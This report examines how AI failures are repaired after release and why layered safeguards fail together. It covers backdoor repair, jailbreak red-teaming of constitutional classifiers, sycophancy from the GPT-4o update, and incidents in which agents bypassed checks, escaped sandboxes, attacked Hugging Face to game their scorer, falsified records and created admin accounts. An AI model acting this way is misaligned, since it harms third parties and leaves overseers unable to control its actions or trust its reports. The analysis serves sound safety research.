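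These tools are of little use if nobody has practised with them. Gekker and colleagues list similar repairs in their 2026 research agenda, including revoking access and returning to a version known to be safe, but describe current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Companies can handle a data leak with established security procedures, but the agenda finds no clear procedures for detecting the problem, tracing its source or repairing it when a model is manipulated, is stolen or acts against its developer's intentions. Gekker and colleagues call for playbooks tested in realistic exercises, tools that can isolate or roll back a model automatically, and clear rules about who may order a disruptive step. The experts they consulted ranked incident response third for cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security.

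Who may order a rollback affects the length of the exposure window. Suppose a bad update makes the chatbot fail once in 1,000 requests, and only one executive may approve a rollback. If nobody can reach that executive for six hours, the chatbot will handle about 2.5 million more requests and fail about 2,500 more times.

### From one report to a whole class of failures

When programmers add a missing check for one kind of malformed image to a browser, it protects against every image of that kind, and they can read the code to see which images it will reject. A developer retraining a model has only an example of the failure and has to work out which other failures it represents.

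Suppose a parent reports that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of one brand of medicine for a four-year-old. The error might affect only that brand, every medicine sold in two strengths, or every question that gives a child's weight in pounds. If the developer trains the model on the reported question alone, the model may then answer that question correctly and still get others wrong. If that question accounted for 1 per cent of the wrong doses, the other 99 per cent would remain, but the repair would appear completely successful when the developer tried the same question again.

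In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) study failures that an attacker causes deliberately, by tampering with training data so that a secret phrase switches off the model's refusals. A user reports a single harmful answer, and the defender doesn't know whether a secret phrase caused it or the model is bad at refusing that kind of request. They say existing ways of retraining a model on such a report often suppress the reported answer but leave the secret phrase working in other requests.

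Their own method first finds the words in the reported prompt that most influenced the harmful answer. They then train the model to refuse many other harmful requests, both with and without those words, and penalise changes to its answers to harmless requests. This gives them a broad set of training examples from one report, but it depends on identifying the right words. That should be easier when an attacker has chosen a phrase to control the model than when an ordinary mistake has no single trigger.

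### What else a repair changes

Programmers can run regression tests to check whether a change has broken something, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model used to do correctly. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for damage close to the repair, where they thought it was most likely to be missed.

They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed unsuitable ones, and tried the remaining 15,314 on eight open models. After automatic screening and a manual review, they kept, for each model, 50 prompts that had produced a usable harmful answer. For each of these prompts, they had another language model write 29 related ones. Nineteen made the same harmful request in another form, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a misspelled version. The other ten were harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original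 and five with the same alarming words. A good repair would make the model refuse the original prompt and its 19 variants but still answer the ten harmless ones.

Canesse and colleagues tried four repairs on four small models. The repairs all use activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal calculations while it writes an answer, without changing its weights. AST makes the same adjustment for every prompt, while the other three methods are designed to be more selective. The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B show how much the side effects can differ. The last column gives the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that developers often use to check a model's general ability.

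| Repair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | None |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 points |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 points |

After the AST repair, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts. With CAST, the share of harmless prompts that the model answered fell by 26 points, but its exam score barely changed, so a developer using the exam as a regression test would have missed the drop.

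The opposite also happened on a Mistral model, which still answered 95.8 per cent of the harmless prompts with AlphaSteer but scored about ten points lower on the exam. The best overall balance was probably AlphaSteer on a small Qwen model, which then refused 92.5 per cent of the harmful prompts, answered 94.2 per cent of the harmless ones and lost about five points on the exam. No repair made any of the four models refuse more than 95.6 per cent of the harmful prompts.

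Canesse and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers. On 202 samples that three people also graded, it agreed with the majority 92.6 per cent of the time. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly reported them, so the repairs probably did slightly more damage, and blocked slightly more of the harmful prompts, than the table shows. The study's main limitation is that activation steering on small open models may not have the same side effects as retraining a large commercial model or adding a filter. The study does show that a repair can look successful on both the reported failure and a general exam while making the model worse at closely related tasks.

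The number of harmless requests a repair blocks depends on how many users make them. Suppose 10,000 of the hypothetical chatbot's 10 million daily requests are harmless questions that resemble the wrong-dose failures. If a repair reduced the share it answered by 26 percentage points, as CAST did on the Llama model, the chatbot would refuse about 2,600 more of them a day. If the repair also prevented nine wrong doses a day, that would be about 290 additional refusals for each wrong dose prevented. That might be worthwhile if a wrong dose could kill a child, but the developer should know the ratio before it decides.

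The developer can check for extra refusals by replaying past conversations with the repaired model. A random sample of 200,000 requests would contain about 200 of these harmless questions, and the repair would cause about 52 extra refusals among them. The developer could easily notice that many if it looked at medical questions separately, but they would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.026 percentage points.

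Developers rarely release a repair on its own. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes an analysis of 143 changelogs published by Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. Only 4.8 per cent of the updates focused on safety and security, while 61.1 per cent could have increased systemic risk. The larger figure includes updates that added features or made a model available to more people, so it doesn't mean most updates made models more dangerous. But if a developer releases a repair with new features and one of the features goes wrong, rolling back the update will also undo the repair.

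### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites a CNN report that ChatGPT told one user it was proud of them after they described stopping their medication and having a spiritual awakening.

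The fault came from a combination of changes. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as correctness and safety, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured more agreeable answers.

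Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

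OpenAI then chose the favourable measurements over the unease of a few testers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The measurements were especially poor evidence in this case because people often enjoy flattery. Asking more users whether they liked the model would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of its popularity without showing whether it was flattering them.

OpenAI's account makes it possible to follow the repair almost day by day:

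| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | OpenAI finished the rollback for free users, with paid users to follow |

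OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early use, including user feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a 29 April post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that all free users had the old version back and that he hoped paid users would have it later that day.

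The exposure window therefore lasted about five days, and OpenAI took no corrective step for roughly the first three. The window was much shorter than the 43 days organisations typically took to patch their software. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the share of replies affected, which outsiders would need to estimate the number of failures. The rollback also couldn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

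The case went about as well as a repair after release can. The previous version didn't have the fault to the same degree, OpenAI controlled every copy, and the behaviour was conspicuous enough for many people to complain at once. A subtler change might have gone unreported for much longer.

OpenAI said it would change its release rules. Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to trying models by hand, and sometimes offer a new model to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be minor.

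These rules address OpenAI's mistake, but they are hard to apply. Testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a safe model, and a company that stopped a release whenever they did would release very little. The volunteers who try a new model early may also be the least likely to ask it about their medication.

### Weights that anyone can download

All of these repairs assume that the developer controls the model, but some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Anyone with the weights can run the model on a private computer, where the developer can't block the user, change the system prompt or switch the model off. The user can also remove any filters supplied with the model and, with enough skill, retrain it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that retraining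 can weaken a model's safeguards.

The developer can publish a corrected version, much as a software company publishes a patch. Most businesses would have reason to install it, since they don't want to give their customers wrong doses. But some businesses will never hear about it, and others will delay installing it because it might disrupt their product. People who use the model to cause harm have a reason to keep the old version, especially if the corrected one would refuse their requests.

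Suppose people are running 100,000 copies of a model that gives a wrong dose once in a million requests, and 90 per cent of them install the correction within a month. If each of the remaining 10,000 copies answers 1,000 requests a day, together they will handle 10 million requests and give about ten wrong doses a day. That number will fall as people abandon the old version, but the developer can't set a date for the last copy to disappear and probably won't know how many are left.

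A developer can still reduce the number of faulty copies. It can ask websites to stop distributing the old version, warn the businesses it knows are using it, and make the correction easy to install. Cloud companies can refuse to offer the faulty version. The model's licence can also require users to update, though this will have little effect on people the developer can't identify.

Open weights have some advantages for repair. A hospital running its own copy can test an update before installing it and keep the old version if the new one is worse, so a change like the April update to GPT-4o wouldn't reach its patients overnight. Outsiders can also write repairs without waiting for the developer. The methods that Canesse and colleagues and Gao and colleagues tested all require access to a model's internal workings, which open weights provide. These advantages make open weights more attractive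 when a careful operator is trying to prevent ordinary mistakes than when the operator is the source of the danger.

A hosted model can lose its protection in the same way if somebody steals its weights. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to control access and choose carefully which partners receive a copy. In another of their imagined cases, a company's most powerful model leaks, and people use it to find ways around the safeguards on a competitor's hosted model. The competitor can't recall the leaked model, so it takes its own offline. It then obtains a copy of the leaked model, uses it to train better defences, and restores its service after further tests.

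## Whether layers of safeguards add up

While a developer works on a repair, other safeguards may stop the failure from doing harm. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about chemical weapons will sometimes start to answer one, so its developer adds a filter to block the answer, and perhaps more safeguards after that. Engineers call this defence in depth, or layered defences. Ee and colleagues take their definition from the US nuclear regulator, which wants "no single layer, no matter how robust," to be the only protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to this idea when describing their safety work.

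### The usual layers

| Layer | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Requests that the model itself can recognise as dangerous |
| Input filter | Dangerous requests, before the model answers |
| Output filter | Dangerous answers, including answers to requests that looked harmless |
| Account checks | People who shouldn't have access, or who return after a suspension |
| Limits on tools | Harmful actions, such as deleting files without permission |
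| Monitoring | Patterns across many requests that look harmless one at a time |
| Human review | Flagged cases that software can't settle |

Most of these layers do little to stop errors that occur without any misuse. If a parent asks about a child's medicine and the chatbot gives the wrong dose, the customer is legitimate, the question is harmless and the answer looks ordinary. A developer therefore has to count, for each danger, only the layers that reduce it.

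Each layer also blocks some harmless requests. If any one of three filters can block a request, and each wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, the hypothetical chatbot with 10 million requests a day could withhold up to 30,000 good answers daily.

### The multiplication argument

If three layers each miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests and fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Building three mediocre layers is usually much easier than building one that fails so rarely. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion.

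The general rule is:

**share missed by all three = share missed by the first × share of those missed by the second × share of those missed by the third**

The simple multiplication is valid only if the second and third layers catch the same share of the requests that reach them as they would of all dangerous requests. Suppose a tenth of the requests that pass the first layer share a feature that defeats the other two. Out of a million dangerous requests, 10,000 pass the first layer, and the 1,000 of those with the feature pass the other two as well. The overall failure rate is then roughly one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than the simple multiplication predicts. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each could still miss 1 per cent of all dangerous requests. If Dung and Mai's ten techniques always failed together, the joint failure probability would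 be 10 per cent, the same as for one technique.

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Ee and colleagues describe a case from January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. Multiplying the failure rates of the four mechanisms, each measured on an intact aircraft, would have badly underestimated the danger.

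### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers once hoped that if several people wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

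Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

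Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently at the 99 per cent confidence level.

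Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misunderstandings.

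The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result.

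Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) supports that distinction. It repeated the task with AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and groups of programs were still more reliable on average than single ones.

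### Independence that nobody can check

Knight and Leveson could detect the shared failures because they happened about once in 800 inputs. Butler and Finelli point out that this kind of experiment stops working when failures are very rare. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions were independent, and so overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. An experiment can therefore show that independence is false, but not that it holds at the failure rates that matter for a life-critical system.

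The same difficulty arises with the three 1 per cent layers. Under the 3/n rule, a developer would need three million dangerous test requests, with none getting through, to support a joint miss rate of one in a million. A smaller test would send 10,000 dangerous requests to the first layer, then send the 100 or so it misses to the other two. If ten of those got through, the developer would have found the shared weakness in the earlier example. If none did, the developer could conclude only that the other two layers jointly miss at most about 3 per cent of what reaches them. That supports a miss rate for all three layers of at most about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times higher than one in a million.

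### Why AI safeguards miss the same cases

Filters and chatbots often learn from much the same text. McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. For example, if a rare chemical's trade name were missing from both models' training data, the chatbot might answer a dangerous question about it and the filter might let the answer through.

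Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers on benchmarks and found more agreement between models that shared a developer or an architecture. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to make more of the same errors as each other, so replacing a filter with a better model won't necessarily make its failures more independent of those of other safeguards.

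*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks, because even forecasters with nothing in common would have correlated errors. An unexpected election result, for example, makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

A developer may also build the filter from the model it guards. McDermid and colleagues raise this possibility for models adapted by further training, because a limitation of the original model could affect both copies. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that even models from different sources can share design choices and evaluation methods. Two companies that use the same test set to find weaknesses may both miss whatever it leaves out.

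The order of the layers can create dependence too. Human reviewers usually see only the cases that software has flagged, so they have no chance to catch the ones it misses, however good they are.

An adversary makes these problems worse by searching for inputs that pass every layer and then reusing them. As with failure-free testing, a joint miss rate (how often every layer misses the same request) measured on random requests gives no upper bound on how often such an attacker succeeds.

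Dung and Mai compared seven methods that developers use, or might use, to make the models themselves safe against seven conditions that might make those methods fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded that many of the methods share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safeguards that operate around a finished model, such as monitoring. But shared weaknesses matter for filters too, because a cruder filter that fails on different cases can add more protection than a better one that fails on many of the same cases. Suppose a first filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests. Adding a second that also misses 1 per cent overall, but half of those the first missed, would reduce the combined miss rate to 0.5 per cent. Adding one that misses 10 per cent, independently of the first, would reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

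### Measuring the overlap

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI safeguards fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested checks that decide whether an AI agent's proposed action may go ahead. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, a set of fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent and an AI judge missed 10.5 per cent. If their failures were independent, 1.4 per cent of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3 per cent did. When two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent, independent failures would have let 1.1 per cent past both, but 5.2 per cent got past, so the second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed.

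The study expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers:

**equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)**

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual rates. By this formula, the two judges count as about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules and one judge as about 2.1. Even a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7 per cent of the cases on its own, added nine catches under a stricter definition of a miss. These results support combining different kinds of checks. But only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, so the true joint miss rate could be from about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. Also, nobody was searching for actions that would get past both.

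Building safeguards differently may not be enough to keep them from failing together when someone is attacking the system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this overlap with a correlation that is zero when failures are unrelated and one when they coincide exactly. The highest value, 0.646, was between two classifiers that read the same model's internal calculations at different depths. That was only 0.026 above the study's baseline, so their shared mechanism seems to explain little of the overlap. This fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that some cases are hard for everyone. If so, a developer can't remove all the overlap by building the next filter differently.

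### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for a layered system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two filters to a Claude model, one that checked requests and one that could stop an answer partway through. They trained the filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

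Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attempt had seemed to succeed, but only because Anthropic had installed the filters incorrectly. Such a mistake is another possible common cause of failure, since layers that work well separately may depend on the same software to connect them.

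The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused more than 95 per cent of attack prompts that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of its training, compared with 14 per cent for the model without filters. Out of 100 attacks, the model alone let 86 through and the full system fewer than five, so the filters stopped about 94 per cent of the attacks that the model alone would have let through. The general multiplication rule requires this figure. The filters also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. For the hypothetical chatbot, the higher refusal rate would mean 38,000 more refusals a day.

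Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. Their production system starts with a probe, a classifier that needs very little computation because it reads the guarded model's own internal calculations while that model writes. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide those cases. They compared this system with three others. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it produced answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

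| System | Serious breaches found | Attempts | Computing cost of the filters | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system's filters use 3.5 per cent as much computing power as the older filters, which the cost column sets at 100. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, the hypothetical chatbot would refuse 5,000 requests a day, some of them rightly.

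The savings are clearer than the improvement in safety. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaches on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The tests also used different guarded models and sometimes different questions and rewards. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They hadn't found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the reward programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

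Cunningham and colleagues also examined why the probe helped. On past attacks, its scores correlated less with the second classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the second classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. They chose the weights for this combination using the same attacks they used to test it, which would inflate the result slightly, although equal weights worked almost as well. This is good evidence that the two classifiers complement each other, but it doesn't show whether the probe, which depends on the guarded model's internal workings, tends to fail on the same requests as the model's own refusals.

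A dangerous request can get through by evading the probe alone, because the second classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags. The second stage mainly lets Anthropic make the probe very sensitive without refusing everything it flags. Multiplying the two classifiers' miss rates would therefore overstate the protection, even if their errors were independent.

### What dependent layers are still worth

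Defenders of layered safeguards can accept all of this and still want more layers. In the earlier example, the shared feature raised the joint miss rate from one in a million to one in a thousand, but that is a tenth of the miss rate for a single layer. The second AI judge in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* was far from independent, but it still halved the number of misses.

Layers can also slow attackers. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the four universal jailbreaks against the older filters took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. The only universal jailbreak against the combined filter took 100 hours. The single serious breach of the production system took 30 hours and wasn't universal. Delays this long discourage casual attackers and give the developer time to suspend an account or retrain a filter, but they end once somebody publishes a working attack.

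Failed attempts can serve as warnings. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counted attempted violations separately from those that took effect. In one set of tests, a Llama 3.1 model attempted a violation in 82 per cent of cases, and outside controls reduced completed violations to 41 per cent of cases. A developer who counted only completed violations would have missed half of the evidence that the model was unsafe. AI companies could record blocked attempts as near misses, but a request that defeats every layer on the first try produces no warning.

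A developer would have to test the layers together to find out how much they help. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* explains that attacking each safeguard separately can't show whether one prompt would defeat them all. Its solution is to run the final prompts from an attack on each safeguard through every other safeguard. Developers could do the same with blocked requests from real use by letting the remaining layers score a request after one of them has blocked it. They would still need people to search a sample of unblocked requests for dangerous ones that every layer missed.

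Measuring delay requires a different experiment. The developer could give equally skilled teams the same time and rewards to attack either the full system or a version with one layer removed. If removing a filter cut the typical time to a serious breach from 30 hours to 25, the filter would be adding about five hours. The developer should also record how many successful attacks set off an alarm before the breach, and how long before, because an alarm is useful only if somebody can respond in time.

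## Stopping AI agents that act on outside systems

If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose for a child, the parent can still prevent the injury by checking the packet before giving the medicine. When an AI agent acts by itself, there may be nobody to catch a mistake before it takes effect. Suppose a pharmacy has an agent reorder its stock overnight, and the agent doubles every quantity by mistake. It could send hundreds of orders before anyone arrives in the morning, and suppliers who never chose to use the agent may already have shipped the goods. The developer can correct the agent, but that doesn't cancel the orders.

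An agent can also do something forbidden through a series of permitted steps. The pharmacy might allow its agent to read customer records, write summaries and email suppliers. If the agent summarises customers' prescriptions and emails the summary to a supplier, it has leaked medical data, even though checking each action separately might not have blocked any of them.

An agent that has gone wrong may keep acting until somebody stops it, so the developer has to contain it long before a permanent repair is ready. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes time to contain among its proposed measures of security.

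### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fairly successful case of containment. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public competition whose instructions said to post results on a code-sharing website. OpenAI told it to post them only on the company's internal chat, but the model spent an hour finding a way to post them on the website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. The leak seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI couldn't take it back.

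In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated check blocked its first attempt, it found a way round the check and wrote in its reasoning that it intended to bypass it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed such behaviour.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It says improving the model's results on those tests also made the model safer in use. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to retain them. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

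The main new safeguard was a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and decides whether the model may continue. This could catch the pharmacy agent's leak, because the sequence it checks would include both the customer records and the email. But it relies on the judgment of a user who wants the task finished and may be tired of false alarms.

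Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, but it timed out before it ran, so the mild outcome was partly luck. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misconduct in the replay, which makes the safeguards harder to judge.

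OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Both this claim and the replay results come from OpenAI itself, which doesn't say how many tasks it replayed, what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught, or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. It also gives no dates for the failures or the pause, so outsiders can't calculate how long the exposure lasted. The case still shows why limited use is valuable, because OpenAI was watching the model and could withdraw it without disrupting any customers.

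OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators found evidence that its agents had attacked another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. It also turned off some of its product safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

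Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

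Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They could already work out the answers, but believed the scoring program would check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. If OpenAI had removed these tasks, or rewarded agents for reporting that a task was impossible, the agents would have had less reason to cheat.

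Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Another doubted that it had permission but went ahead after one of the others posted an approval. Agents can therefore pass bad decisions to each other, which testing a single agent wouldn't reveal.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. According to its technical report, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on 12 May and gained unintended internet access by 26 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.

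On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents again reached the internet through the service, using a route OpenAI had not known about.

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. Dubach, drawing on Hugging Face's own timeline, reports that the agents entered the company's live systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, when it still did not know who was responsible.

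OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, it received an alert about agents interfering with its own infrastructure. It discovered its part in the attack on 20 July, when its investigation connected those agents to it.

Turning off the responsible model would not have been enough. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't remove what the newer version left in other people's systems.

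Monitoring the agents' written reasoning might have stopped the attack sooner. OpenAI already did this for many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not for these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a different kind of attack.

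A monitor also needs an accurate record of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of them. A monitor that follows one agent at a time may miss a plan that hundreds of agents carry out together.

Wijk and colleagues' findings about the agents' behaviour are the best independent evidence on the case, but the team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The team didn't examine how OpenAI handled the incident or its planned repairs, so the dates of the missed warnings come from OpenAI alone.

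### Breaches that took months to find

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which helped run the tests. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

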